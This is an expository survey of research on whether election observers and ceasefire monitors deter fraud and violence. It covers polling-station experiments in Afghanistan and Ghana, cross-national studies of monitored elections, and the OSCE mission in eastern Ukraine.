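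Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 18.9% of the centres that did not receive the letter and 8.1% of those that did. In each province, Callen and Long also identified the candidate with the strongest political connections, such as links to President Hamid Karzai or to senior election officials. These candidates averaged about 21 votes at a polling station without the letter and about 15 with it. Votes for candidates without known connections did not change. This pattern fits a reduction in fraud, since a letter to a manager should not make honest voters turn against well-connected candidates.

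The direct measure of fraud, the difference between the photographed and published numbers, is less conclusive because many forms were missing. Field staff obtained photographs of 20% of the forms at centres with the letter and 15% at the others. If the letter persuaded some managers to post forms they would otherwise have hidden, the two groups of photographs are not comparable.

Callen and Long deal with this by calculating a best and a worst case. For candidates connected to the provincial official in charge of adding up the votes, they had usable figures from 16% of polling stations in the letter group and 11.2% in the other group. They assume that the letter only ever made a form more likely to appear, which means about 30% of the observations in the letter group would have been missing without it. Removing these observations leaves an average change of 7.8 votes if they were the ones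 with the least fraud, and zero if they were the ones with the most. The average in the group without letters was 17.2, so the letter reduced fraud by between 9.4 and 17.2 votes per candidate and station. With sampling error included, a small increase in fraud is also possible. The evidence for deterrence comes mainly from the results on thefts and on votes for connected candidates.

The data on thefts have their own weakness, because field staff collected them by asking people who lived nearby. The sample is also unusual. To keep staff safe, Callen and Long used only polling centres in provincial capitals with the best security rating, but most Afghan polling centres were in rural areas.

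People who cheated in Afghanistan also risked more than publicity, because a separate Electoral Complaints Commission could cancel votes. In 2010 it threw out about a quarter of the ballots, which changed the winners of 30 seats. In terms of the deterrence condition, the letter raised the chance of detection where there was already a fair chance that someone would act on evidence of fraud. The letter might have had less effect if the photographs could only have embarrassed people.

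Fraud also seems to have fallen at nearby centres. Having a neighbour within one kilometre that received the letter was associated with a further reduction of about seven votes for connected candidates. Managers may have talked to each other, or cheats may have assumed that the researchers would photograph the whole area. Callen and Long call these tests speculative because they did not randomise how many of a centre's neighbours received letters. If fraud did fall at nearby centres, they slightly underestimated the letters' effect, because some of those centres were in their comparison group.

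Berman, Callen and colleagues (2019), in *Election Fairness and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan*, studied how a randomly assigned anti-fraud measure affected people's attitudes to the government. Where the measure reduced misconduct, people were more likely to regard Afghanistan as a democracy and more willing to report insurgents to the security forces. In this case, the government gained legitimacy from an election that really was cleaner.

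### How to separate deterrence from displacement

An observer might reduce fraud at nearby polling stations, as seems to have happened in Afghanistan, or increase it there because the cheats have moved. If every district has some observers, researchers cannot tell these effects apart just by assigning observers to stations at random. They need to first choose some districts at random to have no observers, then randomly choose which stations to observe in the remaining districts. This two-level design produces three groups: stations with an observer, stations without one in a district that has observers elsewhere, and stations in districts with no observers.

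Suppose cheats would stuff ballot boxes at 20% of stations if nobody watched, and observers cover half the stations in the districts they visit. In every row of the table, the share of observed stations with stuffed ballot boxes falls from 20% to 4%.

| What the cheats do | Fraud at observed stations | Fraud at unobserved stations in the same districts | Gap between the two | Overall fraud in districts with observers | Fraud in districts without observers |
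|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up, and stay away from neighbouring stations too | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 8% | 20% |
| Give up at observed stations only | 4% | 20% | 16 points | 12% | 20% |
| Move half of the prevented fraud | 4% | 28% | 24 points | 16% | 20% |
| Move all of it | 4% | 36% | 32 points | 20% | 20% |

A researcher who uses a lottery only to choose which stations get observers would mistake the gap in the fourth column, between observed and unobserved stations, for the observers' effect. That gap is largest when observers have not reduced fraud overall and smallest when they have reduced it the most. Districts without observers provide the missing baseline. Comparing their fraud rate with the overall rate in districts with observers gives the net effect, and comparing it with the rate at unobserved stations in those districts shows whether observers raised or lowered fraud there.

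To estimate the observers' effect, researchers need outcome data from districts that no observer visited, so they cannot rely on the observers' own reports. The estimate will also be too high if cheats move fraud into those districts, because this raises the baseline against which the observed districts are compared.

### Voter registration in Ghana, 2008

Ichino and Schündeln used this design in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* to study the 13-day voter registration period before Ghana's 2008 election. The Electoral Commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million, which left more names on the provisional register than the estimated number of adults in Ghana. Some people had re-registered by mistake after losing their cards, but both main parties were also busing supporters to registration centres. Extra names help a party that plans to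 add fraudulent votes later, because a turnout above the number of registered voters would reveal the fraud.

Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups in four of the country's ten regions. They sorted constituencies into groups of three with similar election results in 2004 and drew one from each group to receive observers, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas, the smaller units in which people register. Observers visited these areas unannounced, for an hour or two at first and for up to a day on later visits. The study measured the growth in registered voters between 2004 and 2008, which averaged about 26% across its 868 electoral areas.

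The simplest comparison, which ignored neighbouring areas, showed no significant effect. When Ichino and Schündeln took account of observers within five kilometres, they found three effects. An observer reduced registration growth in the area by about 3.5 percentage points. Each observer in a neighbouring area raised growth there by about 2.7 points. Growth was also about 4.1 points lower throughout constituencies with observers, perhaps because party workers heard that observers were present. The table shows the combined effects, relative to areas in constituencies that had no observers.

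| Electoral area | Difference in registration growth |
|---|---|
| Has an observer, with none in neighbouring areas | 7.6 points lower |
| Has an observer, with one in a neighbouring area | 5.9 points lower |
| Has no observer, with none in neighbouring areas | 4.1 points lower |
| Has no observer, with one in a neighbouring area | 1.4 points lower |

If the pattern continues linearly, an area with no observer and two observed neighbours would gain about 1.3 points more than it would with no observers in the constituency.

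The observers did some good on balance. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies would have had about 4,600 more registrations without them. Some of the registrations the observers prevented in one place reappeared a few kilometres away, as one would expect if party workers with buses and telephones were avoiding them. This displacement was stronger at shorter distances.

The estimate for whole constituencies is the least certain. Its p-value is 0.086, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about one time in twelve. Without this estimate, the evidence that observers reduced registrations overall would be much weaker. The researchers also could not tell fraudulent registrations from honest ones. Observers might have made officials work more slowly or check people more carefully, which could have sent eligible voters elsewhere. Ichino and Schündeln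 surveyed officials afterwards to check this. About 60% of those who reported having observers said that registrants had to show identification, compared with 56% of those who reported none, so the observers do not seem to have made officials much stricter. However, many of the officials surveyed had not worked during registration, so their answers are only a rough guide.

### Fraud and violence in Ghana, 2012

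Four years later, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, ran an experiment on election day itself, again with Ghanaian observers. They found less fraud and less violence at polling stations with an observer.

The effect of observers on other stations depended on how competitive the area was. Where one party dominated, it moved fraud to stations without observers, while in competitive areas party activists moved violence instead. Asunka and colleagues explain this by how much local organisation each tactic requires. To move fraud, a party needs cooperative officials at another station and rivals too weak to interfere, and it is more likely to have both in its stronghold. A few activists can move intimidation to another station without much help.

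*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a brief from EGAP, a network of governance researchers, measures fraud partly by overvoting, in which a station reports more votes than it has registered voters. In districts with many observers, overvoting at stations without observers rose by a modest 13% on average, so EGAP concludes that the observers reduced fraud overall. But at these stations, fraud fell in competitive districts and rose substantially in the two main parties' strongholds.

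This makes it hard to decide where to send observers. A party can most easily avoid them in its stronghold, so a few observers there may do little except move the fraud elsewhere. In a competitive district, the same number might deter fraud even at stations they never visit, though the violence may move.

The model in *Stealing an election* predicted that observers would push parties from fraud towards violence. The Ghanaian results only partly support this. Violence was lower at polling stations with observers, where the pressure to change tactics should have been greatest, and increased elsewhere only in competitive areas.

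Overvoting is also a crude measure of fraud. If a station has 600 registered voters and 350 vote, a party can add 200 false ballots without exceeding the register. A more careful party might therefore have moved fraud in the competitive districts too, in amounts too small to produce overvoting. The inflated register of 2008 makes this a real possibility, since every false name leaves room for another false vote.

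### Changing the method instead of the place

A party can also change how it cheats without moving elsewhere. Sjoberg (2012), in *Making Voters Count*, studied five elections in three countries, with domestic observers assigned at random. Sjoberg distinguishes fraud by officials inside the polling station, such as stuffing the ballot box, from manipulation of voters outside it. International observers spent less than an hour at a station on average, so officials could stop cheating until the observers left. Domestic observers often stayed all day, which gave a party more reason to change its method.

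Observers lowered official turnout by one to three percentage points, which suggests less ballot stuffing, because stuffed ballots add to turnout. Sjoberg also tested the final digits of the reported results. In honest results from reasonably large polling stations, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about a tenth of the time, whereas people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. In Georgia's 2008 election, the final digits were closer to evenly distributed at stations with observers.

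Evidence from Georgia also suggests that parties changed their methods in response to observers. Early in the day, turnout was lower at stations with observers, as would be expected if officials were stuffing ballot boxes at the others. In the evening, the observers' effect on turnout became positive. Sjoberg interprets this to mean that parties that could no longer invent votes went out to find real voters.

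It is less clear whether this counts as misconduct. Paying or threatening people to vote would be misconduct, but driving them to the polling station is ordinary campaigning, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from turnout figures. If it was mostly campaigning, the observers did more good than the fall in turnout suggests, because they made a party compete for votes it would otherwise have forged. A study that looked only at turnout for the whole day could easily have missed this change, because part of the observers' effect would have cancelled out.

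### The limits of comparing polling stations

All of these experiments compare places within a single election, which limits what researchers can learn about observers who publish reports. A mission's report covers the whole election. If fear of the report makes a government behave better at every polling station, the improvement is the same at stations with and without observers, so comparing them does not reveal it. The experiments measure only the effect of having an observer in the room or, in Afghanistan, of receiving a letter. The Afghan experiment comes closest to testing the threat of exposure, because the researchers announced a specific record of a specific place.

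For a similar reason, stations without observers don't reliably show what would happen in an election without a mission. Missions keep their routes secret, so officials at any station may expect a visit. If that makes them more careful, comparing observed and unobserved stations understates the mission's effect. If the displacement of fraud to unobserved stations matters more, the comparison overstates it. The constituencies without observers in Ghana help with this problem, but the parties there still knew that observers were present in the country.

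Researchers also cannot study what happened before election day by assigning observers to polling stations by lottery on the day. A government that bars a rival from running or controls the television news affects every polling station, so stations with and without observers will look equally clean. Ichino and Schündeln could study registration only because they held their lottery before it began. They did not find out whether the parties made up for lost registrations on election day. They suggest that years of election-day observation may have pushed Ghana's parties towards tampering with the register. Comparisons between countries are a better way to test this.

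Estimating the effect of observers on a whole country requires further assumptions. Ichino and Schündeln calculate that the same density of observers across Ghana would have prevented about 87,000 registrations. The official margin in Ghana's presidential runoff that year was less than 50,000 votes, so an effect of this size could have mattered. But Ichino and Schündeln warn that the constituencies they studied did not represent the country and that the effects might change if observers were everywhere. Observers can also change who takes part in an election. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Hyde and Emily Beaulieu as finding that opposition parties are more likely to boycott elections with international monitors, because a party has the most to lose when monitors endorse a rigged election. A boycott removes a party from the ballot at every polling station, so comparing stations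 could not reveal this effect.

Finally, the experiments provide little evidence about places where everyone expects to be watched. If observers covered every polling station, parties could not move their fraud to unobserved ones and would have more reason to change their methods or cheat earlier. They would also have time to learn what observers usually miss. Callen and Long tested a technique that was new to Afghan officials, and nobody knows whether a second letter would have worked as well. *RED*, a collection of Russian election data through 2024, describes a similar gap in research on Russia, where much of the work on fraud and intimidation contains little analysis of how they change over time.

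## Statistical comparisons across many elections and ceasefires

Researchers study observers' effect on ceasefires and whole elections by comparing those that had observers with those that did not. Unlike in the polling-station experiments, observers were not assigned at random.

### The selection problem

Observers go where governments invite them, and they give priority to elections that worry them. These two habits bias comparisons in opposite directions.

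Observers can appear to reduce or increase fraud because of which elections they attend, even if they have no effect. Suppose 200 governments hold elections, half of them honest and half fraudulent, and observers change nothing. If honest governments are more willing to invite observers, observers might attend 80 of the honest elections and 40 of the fraudulent ones. A researcher would then find that 67% of observed elections were honest, compared with 25% of the others, and might conclude that observers reduce fraud. If observers instead skip the elections they expect to go well, they might attend 30 honest elections and 60 fraudulent ones. Only 33% of observed elections would then be honest, compared with 64% of the others, and observers would appear to increase fraud.

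Hyde's signalling argument implies that the first bias was strong when only honest governments had reason to invite observers, and that it weakened as governments that cheated began inviting them too. The OSCE creates the second bias by sending full missions where public confidence is low.

Researchers can reduce the bias by controlling for a country's income, its past elections and similar factors. They can also use matching, which pairs each observed election with a similar unobserved one and discards elections without a close match. Both methods adjust only for measured factors. Two countries might have the same income and history of fraud, but one has a new president who has privately decided to hold an honest vote and therefore invites observers. Researchers who matched these two elections would attribute the effect of the president's decision to the observers.

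An instrumental variable could solve this selection problem. It would have to influence whether observers come and affect the outcome in no other way. Good ones are rare because most things that attract observers to a country are also related to its politics.

### Are monitored elections cleaner?

Judith Kelley's data cover 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of which had international monitors. Her project coded some 40,000 pages of documents from more than 600 monitoring missions (Kelley 2012, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*). Such documents exist only for monitored elections, so the project also coded the US State Department's human rights reports, which cover both monitored and unmonitored elections.

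Kelley counts a monitoring organisation as high quality if it criticised at least half of the elections it attended that either the State Department or other monitors judged highly problematic. Eight organisations qualified, including the Carter Center, the OSCE and the Organization of American States. The comparison below leaves out single-party states, countries that the research group Freedom House rated free, first multiparty elections and elections that followed a war or a coup.

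| Monitors at the election | Elections of acceptable quality | Elections that changed who held power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 61% | 35% |
| Low-quality only | 49% | 15% |
| None | 48% | 12% |

Elections with only low-quality monitors look almost the same as elections with none, so the presence of foreign observers alone seems to achieve little. Elections with high-quality monitors were acceptable 13 percentage points more often than elections without monitors. Some of that difference could come from deterrence and some from honest governments choosing strict monitors.

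The figures for changes of power suggest that selection accounts for part of the difference. Even if strict monitors made 13 more elections in every hundred acceptable, and incumbents lost all 13 when they would otherwise have won, changes of power would rise by only 13 percentage points. The actual gap is 23. Monitors may also have improved elections that still fell short of acceptable, but strict organisations probably work more often in countries where incumbents can lose. Strict monitors also find more fraud, which creates a bias in the other direction, because an election they attend may get a worse rating than an equally bad one that nobody examined.

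According to Kelley, monitoring works best in countries that are already in transition, have domestic pressure for reform and face foreign governments willing to use their leverage. It works poorly amid violence, in winner-take-all systems and where leaders do not intend to give up power. This pattern fits the deterrence condition, but selection would also produce it, because elections in a country in transition may well improve without monitors. Kelley describes a dilemma for the monitoring organisations, since the countries most receptive to their advice are the ones that need it least.

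Many governments cheat even when observers are present. Using the strictest verdict any organisation gave each election, Kelley finds moderate or serious problems in over half of monitored elections. Monitors judged more than a fifth unacceptable.

### Why monitors endorse flawed elections

Kelley's *D-Minus Elections* (2009) examined why election monitors, who depend on their credibility, sometimes approve badly flawed elections. Outright cheating and major legal defects made monitors more likely to denounce an election. Administrative problems, such as chaotic voter lists and partisan election commissions, had little effect on the verdict, even though monitors often complained about them. A government might have created such disorder deliberately, but monitors can seldom rule out incompetence.

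Monitoring organisations also have interests of their own. Large intergovernmental bodies have the most money and the best contacts, but Kelley finds that small nongovernmental organisations criticise elections more freely. A large investment in an election can also compromise a monitor. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1996, the OSCE both supervised and judged the election, while its funders wanted to see that their money had achieved something. Kelley finds many cases of excessive leniency and no evidence that monitors invented fraud. If monitors do err mainly towards leniency, the harshest verdict is usually the most believable when they disagree.

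Leniency also varies by region. In *Double standards*, Dodsworth found that Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. The analysis covers more than 600 elections in 138 countries between 1991 and 2012 (Dodsworth, *Do international observers go easy on African elections*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Until 2001, the difference arose partly because observers tolerated bad elections that improved on earlier ones. Dodsworth finds the difference after that much harder to explain, though fear of setting off violence and a wish to protect relations with strategic partners seem to have discouraged criticism.

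To show that observers judge African elections by a different standard, researchers need a measure of each election's true quality. If the errors in that measure differ between Africa and elsewhere, they could look like a double standard. Leniency can also distort other research, because scholars use observers' verdicts to help measure democracy and fraud. A lenient verdict can make an election look cleaner in the data and make the observers look more effective than they were.

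### Do observers cause boycotts?

In Emily Beaulieu and Susan Hyde's explanation for boycotts of monitored elections, governments that expect observers switch to forms of manipulation that observers tend to miss or forgive. The opposition then refuses to take part because it expects the observers to endorse an election that doesn't deserve it.

*Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?* (Kelley 2011) counts 123 boycotts in 1,111 multiparty elections between 1975 and 2004. In the raw data, opposition parties boycotted 16% of monitored elections and 8% of unmonitored ones.

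Kelley thinks selection explains the difference, and the counts support this even before any matching. Established democracies held about half of the elections but had only eight of the boycotts, and monitors seldom went there. The other 561 elections had 115 boycotts, and monitors attended 335 of these elections. However the eight boycotts were split between monitored and unmonitored elections, the boycott rates outside established democracies must be roughly 19% to 21% with monitors and 20% to 23% without. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from including places like Western Europe in the comparison.

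Kelley then matched elections on pre-election cheating, violence, legal and administrative problems, any boycott of the previous election and the country's level of freedom. In the matched sample, opposition parties boycotted 29.3% of elections without monitors and 18.8% of those with them. For high-quality monitors the figures were 28.0% and 13.6%. Low-quality monitors had no detectable effect. Kelley argues that opposition parties expect a reputable organisation to reduce fraud or at least expose it, which gives them a reason to compete.

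The matching deals well with the objection that observers go to troubled elections, but less well with bargains between governments and their opponents. Before Guyana's elections in the early 1990s, opposition parties threatened a boycott and demanded both reforms and observers. They got both and took part. Such an election counts as a success for monitors in the data, though the reforms may have mattered just as much. A government willing to admit strict observers is probably willing to make other concessions, some of which the data don't include. Kelley's results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that observers commonly provoke boycotts, but weaker evidence that observers prevent them.

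Beaulieu and Hyde may still be right about some lenient monitors. Opposition parties boycotted about two-thirds of elections when the African Union was the only monitor present, compared with about a quarter when other monitors were also there. Kelley warns that the elections the African Union monitored alone were often blatantly fraudulent, which by itself could have caused the boycotts.

### Does monitoring damage courts and the press?

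Displacement can do more harm than the original fraud, because a party that takes over the courts and the television news damages institutions that people need every day, while stuffing ballot boxes corrupts one election. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno examined this possibility in 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, they found that high-quality monitoring was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom.

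Their example is Armenia, where the OSCE condemned the fraud in the 2003 presidential election. Before the 2007 parliamentary elections, President Robert Kocharian's government encouraged biased media coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for it. Pro-government parties won, and monitors judged the election acceptable.

Selection could produce the same correlation. If monitors choose countries where democracy is already in danger, courts and newspapers there may decline whether or not anyone observes the election. A government that plans to tighten its control may also want a respected organisation's approval first. Simpser and Donno used an instrumental variable to address this, which is more ambitious than matching, but their result depends on the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through monitoring. If reforming governments are more eager to invite strict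 monitors, however, a simple comparison would understate the damage.

Kelley's data on irregularities seem to contradict the idea that governments replace blatant cheating with subtler administrative problems. Nearly 27% of 419 monitored elections had major blatant cheating, the kind monitors would find hard to excuse, which means many governments had not switched to subtler methods. Of the elections with major administrative problems, two-thirds also had major blatant cheating. When countries reduced their blatant cheating, their administrative problems usually stayed the same or lessened.

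But the disagreement is partly about categories. Kelley counts restrictions on the media as blatant cheating, while Simpser and Donno treat them as something a government may turn to when it can no longer stuff ballot boxes. A government that switched from stuffing ballot boxes to restricting the media could therefore stay in the same category in Kelley's data. Kelley looked for shifts from election day to the pre-election period and found no sign that monitors caused them, but accepts that the analysis would miss fully covert manipulation. Both sides could also be right, if most cheats are clumsy but a minority learn from a bad report and do lasting damage.

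### Violence after observers expose fraud

Daxecker (2012), in *The cost of exposing cheating*, studied whether credible reports of fraud lead to violence. She examined 189 rounds of African elections between 1997 and 2009, 37% of which had at least one reputable monitoring mission, and measured violence as the number of conflict events in the three months after each round.

Daxecker's model predicts 4.4 conflict events after an election with neither serious fraud nor reputable observers, and 23.4 after one with both. The difference includes the effect of the fraud as well as any effect of the observers, and fraud could anger people without any foreign report. The evidence about observers is that fraud was more strongly associated with violence when they were present than when they were absent.

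Observers may go where they expect violence, which would make them appear to cause it. To account for this, Daxecker matched elections on earlier violence, earlier fraud, political stability, democracy and income. The result held in the 135 rounds that remained. One version of the matched analysis also showed signs of less violence when observers attended a clean election, which would fit with their approval reassuring the losers, but that finding was weaker and did not appear consistently.

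Measurement is a harder problem. Daxecker took judgments of fraud from the State Department's reports, which often rely on observers when they are present. The observed elections judged fraudulent may therefore be those with unusually clear evidence of fraud, and that evidence could start protests by itself. The outcome measure also includes battles and attacks that may be unrelated to an election.

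Events in Ethiopia in 2005 fit Daxecker's account. European Union observers reported counting irregularities at half the polling stations they observed, and opposition parties used observers' findings in their complaints. Someone leaked an internal report that contradicted the early official results. Protests followed, and the government carried out most of the violence.

None of this shows that monitoring increases violence overall, because the election monitor's curse would produce the same pattern.

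Observers may also affect when violence happens. GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, summarises a study of 301 African election rounds between 1990 and 2009. It links the calm of many election days, even after violent campaigns, to the growth of international observation. If parties do their intimidating before most observers arrive, a calm election day is poor evidence that observers have prevented violence.

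### When outside powers punish a bad report

Critical reports have influenced foreign aid decisions and occasionally helped remove leaders, as *Blaming the Refs* notes, but many governments have survived them without much trouble.

In *Defending Democratic Norms* (2013), Daniela Donno examines why outside governments and regional organisations punish some rigged elections and ignore others. The data run to 2008 and include the verdicts of nine monitoring groups. Donno argues that outsiders are reluctant to punish a valuable ally and find it easier to do nothing while the facts are in dispute. Credible observers can help settle the dispute by establishing what happened, but they can do little about the reluctance to punish an ally.

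Selection can bias these comparisons too. Observers condemn the worst elections, which outsiders might have punished even without a report, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the report's influence. But if observers often go to strategically important countries that outsiders are unwilling to punish, the comparison could hide that influence.

The type of misconduct also affects the international response. Before Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the authorities cracked down on independent news media and somebody poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the United States and the European Union did not condemn the election until evidence of falsified votes appeared. A government that notices this has good reason to cheat before election day.

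### Low-quality monitors

Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election shows how friendly observers can put the facts in dispute. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of post-Soviet countries, called the election open and free in a 10-page report. Another regional group declared that the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

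*Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) defines low-quality monitors as groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Some send a few people only for election day, visit few or no polling stations, and praise the vote before the polls close.

These groups are hard to identify. Counting how often a group approves of elections would penalise one that happened to attend good elections. Kelley's test avoids this by using only highly problematic elections, but it requires an independent judgment of each election and a fairly long record for each group, and many newer groups have observed only once or twice.

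Sunn Bush and colleagues therefore rely on outward signs. They collected data on 141 groups that observed 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, leaving out long-established rich democracies. Their first test is whether a group signed the 2005 Declaration of Principles, and 107 had not. The second is whether more than half of a group's final reports were missing or shorter than three pages, which was true of 113. High-quality groups' reports averaged 43 pages. The two tests classify 119 of the 141 groups (84%) the same way.

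Both tests can misclassify observer groups. A competent group that observes one election might not sign the Declaration because it has never heard of it, while a lenient group can sign with few consequences. The African Union signed, so the first test does not class it as low-quality, although Kelley found that it rarely criticised elections. Report length is also a poor guide to honesty, and a group that knows about the second test could easily write longer reports.

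By the first measure, low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable, and by the end of the period the two kinds of monitor attended about the same number. Most low-quality groups are much less active than the OSCE's election office, which observed 243 elections. The Commonwealth of Independent States observed 87, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security organisation that includes Russia and China, 42.

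Sunn Bush and colleagues find only limited support for the idea that governments invite low-quality monitors because they plan to cheat. After controlling for other factors, they find that a country's level of democracy does not consistently predict whether it hosts such monitors. Ties to Russia are a better predictor. In their model, a country that exports nothing to Russia has a 42% chance of hosting them, and one that sends a quarter of its exports there has a 60% chance. Membership of regional organisations with mostly authoritarian members also seems to matter, though that result weakens once they account for organisations that include Russia.

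Botswana is a democracy but often hosts low-quality monitors from southern African organisations, so the presence of such monitors is weak evidence of planned fraud. Their effects are also hard to measure. If less protest follows elections with low-quality monitors, the reason might be Russian support for the government or the country's ties to authoritarian neighbours. Estimates would exaggerate the monitors' power to legitimise an election if those governments were already harder to challenge, and understate it if governments brought in friendly monitors mainly when they feared trouble.

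Maria Debre and Lee Morgenbesser argue that even poor monitors can persuade the public, partly because they recruit retired politicians and imitate the practices of serious missions. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's mission to Russia's March 2024 presidential election called the vote "transparent, credible and democratic", according to Global Americans' *Has Election Observation Evolved for the Better?* A voter who read only that phrase could not tell how thoroughly the mission had observed the election.

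Experiments avoid the selection problem. In Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather's experiment in Tunisia, observers from the Arab League raised confidence in an election more than observers from the European Union or the United States, whose methods were better. Tunisians considered the Arab League relatively capable and unbiased. People seem to judge observers partly by where they come from, which could help a government that knows which nationalities its citizens trust. The survey experiment in Turkey by Morrison and colleagues is consistent with this, since a favourable verdict softened the effect of a critical one.

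These experiments measure opinions, and a change of opinion doesn't necessarily keep a government in power. Sunn Bush and colleagues leave open whether incumbents are more likely to survive an election when low-quality monitors endorse it. There is good evidence that such monitors can mislead people, but the claim that they help keep governments in power is still mostly an inference.

### Does monitoring make ceasefires last?

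Roughly a third of the more than 2,000 ceasefires reached between 1989 and 2018 provided for third-party monitoring. Much as with elections, selection distorts comparisons between monitored and unmonitored cases. Monitoring can look more effective than it is because parties that mean to stop fighting have less reason to refuse monitors, or less effective because outsiders concentrate on the ceasefires most likely to collapse.

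Virginia Page Fortna has done the best-known work on this question. In an early study of 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945, Fortna estimated the risk that war would resume, controlling for factors such as how decisively the fighting had ended and how often the two countries had fought before. Peace lasted longer after agreements with stronger provisions, including demilitarised zones, joint commissions to settle disputes, and international peacekeepers or monitors.

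In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna examined ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 1999. Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases, so a comparison without controls would understate their effect. After adjusting for this, Fortna estimated that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

Many of those peacekeepers were armed, so the figure does not estimate the effect of monitors who can only report. But Fortna also found that missions relying on the parties' consent did about as well as missions authorized to use force, which suggests that much of the benefit did not come from military strength. Monitors can reassure each side that the other is not preparing an attack, and they can stop an accidental shooting from turning into a battle. Both require parties that would prefer peace if they could trust each other. That preference can be measured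 only partly, so Fortna's estimates of the monitors' effect may still partly reflect the parties' good intentions.

In a 2013 study, Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon reached a less encouraging result for unarmed observers. They compared monthly numbers of UN troops, police and observers in African conflicts between 1991 and 2008 with the number of civilians killed by armed groups. Larger numbers of observers were associated with more killings, while larger numbers of troops and police were associated with fewer. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month with no troops and fewer than two with 8,000.

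A second study, published in 2014, looked at battle deaths in African civil wars between 1992 and 2011. Deploying 10,000 troops was associated with a drop of about 70% in these deaths. Deploying police or observers was not associated with a similar drop.

Selection probably makes the troops look less effective than they are, because the UN sends large forces to very violent wars. It could also explain why observers seem harmful. If the UN sends a small team of observers when a conflict is getting worse and waits to decide about troops, killings will rise after the observers arrive even if the observers have no effect. Hultman and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing for how violent each conflict had recently been, but diplomats on the ground may see an escalation coming before it appears in monthly data. Another possibility is that the observers' arrival really did make things worse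 for a time, because armed groups expected stronger forces later and killed more people while only observers were present.

This finding conflicts with Fortna's work less than it seems to, because Fortna studied what happens after fighting stops, while Hultman and colleagues included wars that were still going on. Observers can help two armies that both want a ceasefire but distrust each other, but they cannot protect a village from a militia that wants to attack it. Reporting a massacre will also do little to deter the next one if nobody is prepared to respond.

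## Case studies of ceasefire missions

Monitored ceasefires tend to last longer than others, as PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) also notes. Statistics show little about how a monitor's report affects a commander at the front, but the histories of individual missions show more. One of the fullest records is from eastern Ukraine, where the OSCE ran what was then the world's largest dedicated ceasefire monitoring operation.

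### A civilian mission in a war

On 21 March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea, the OSCE's 57 states agreed to send a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. Both Russia and Ukraine belong to the OSCE, which decides by consensus, so diplomats settled on a mandate vague enough for everyone to accept. Monitors were to gather information, report on security and encourage dialogue. The first of them arrived in Kyiv within a day, before the war in the east had begun.

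In the spring of 2014, fighting broke out in the Donbas region between Ukraine and Russian-backed armed groups. In the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, negotiators called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons, and assigned the OSCE to monitor both. The OSCE's states never updated the monitoring mission's mandate, mainly because they feared they could not agree on a new one.

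Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025), in *Presence without Power*, draw on nine interviews with former mission staff and officials to explain the trouble this caused. The agreements did not define a ceasefire violation, and the parties disputed where the front line ran, so monitors could not easily tell whether a gun had been moved back far enough. Mission leaders never wrote the usual plan that turns a mandate into specific tasks, and some monitors struggled to explain their presence to people near the front.

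The mission grew to about 1,400 members, including some 800 civilian monitors from more than 40 countries, according to *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's study of the mission's first five years. The monitors were unarmed. Some outsiders wanted to arm them, but a former leader of the mission asked Friedrich and Mackiewicz what use a gun would be against artillery.

### What the monitors could see

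Patrols recorded what they saw and heard, which often meant counting explosions. On 11 August 2016, for example, monitors in the town of Avdiivka heard 25 explosions they could not identify, along with machine-gun fire a few kilometres to the south. The mission also used drones, satellite images, acoustic sensors and cameras at the places with the most fighting. In 2020 and 2021, the cameras detected up to a third of all recorded violations.

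Between 2016 and 2021 the mission documented more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations, or nearly 700 a day. That total is a poor measure of harm, because troops who fire sixty bursts into an empty field add far more to it than troops who destroy a house with one shell. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, the ceasefire researchers Verjee and Sticher recommend using technology to focus on the important violations instead of trying to count everything.

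Access was worst in the areas outside government control. The daily reports listed when and where patrols were turned back. Troops jammed the mission's drones and destroyed its cameras. After a paramedic with the mission died in April 2017, contributing governments accepted less risk, and some recalled their monitors mid-patrol. Ukraine had also lost control of about 400 kilometres of its border with Russia, where soldiers and weapons could cross. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossing points until 2021, and satellite images revealed only some of the other traffic.

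These restrictions reduced what monitors could record and also biased it. Friedrich and Mackiewicz found that monitors ended up concentrating on the government's side of the line. A party that lets patrols through gives them more chances to find violations, so obstruction hid misconduct and could make the other side look worse to anyone who compared the two sides' totals.

To verify that heavy weapons had left the front, monitors needed to know how many each side owned and where they were. Without this information, a patrol could count the guns in a storage yard but could not tell whether others were still in the trenches. The chief monitor, Ertuğrul Apakan, asked for it repeatedly, but the parties still had not supplied it four years after the second Minsk agreement.

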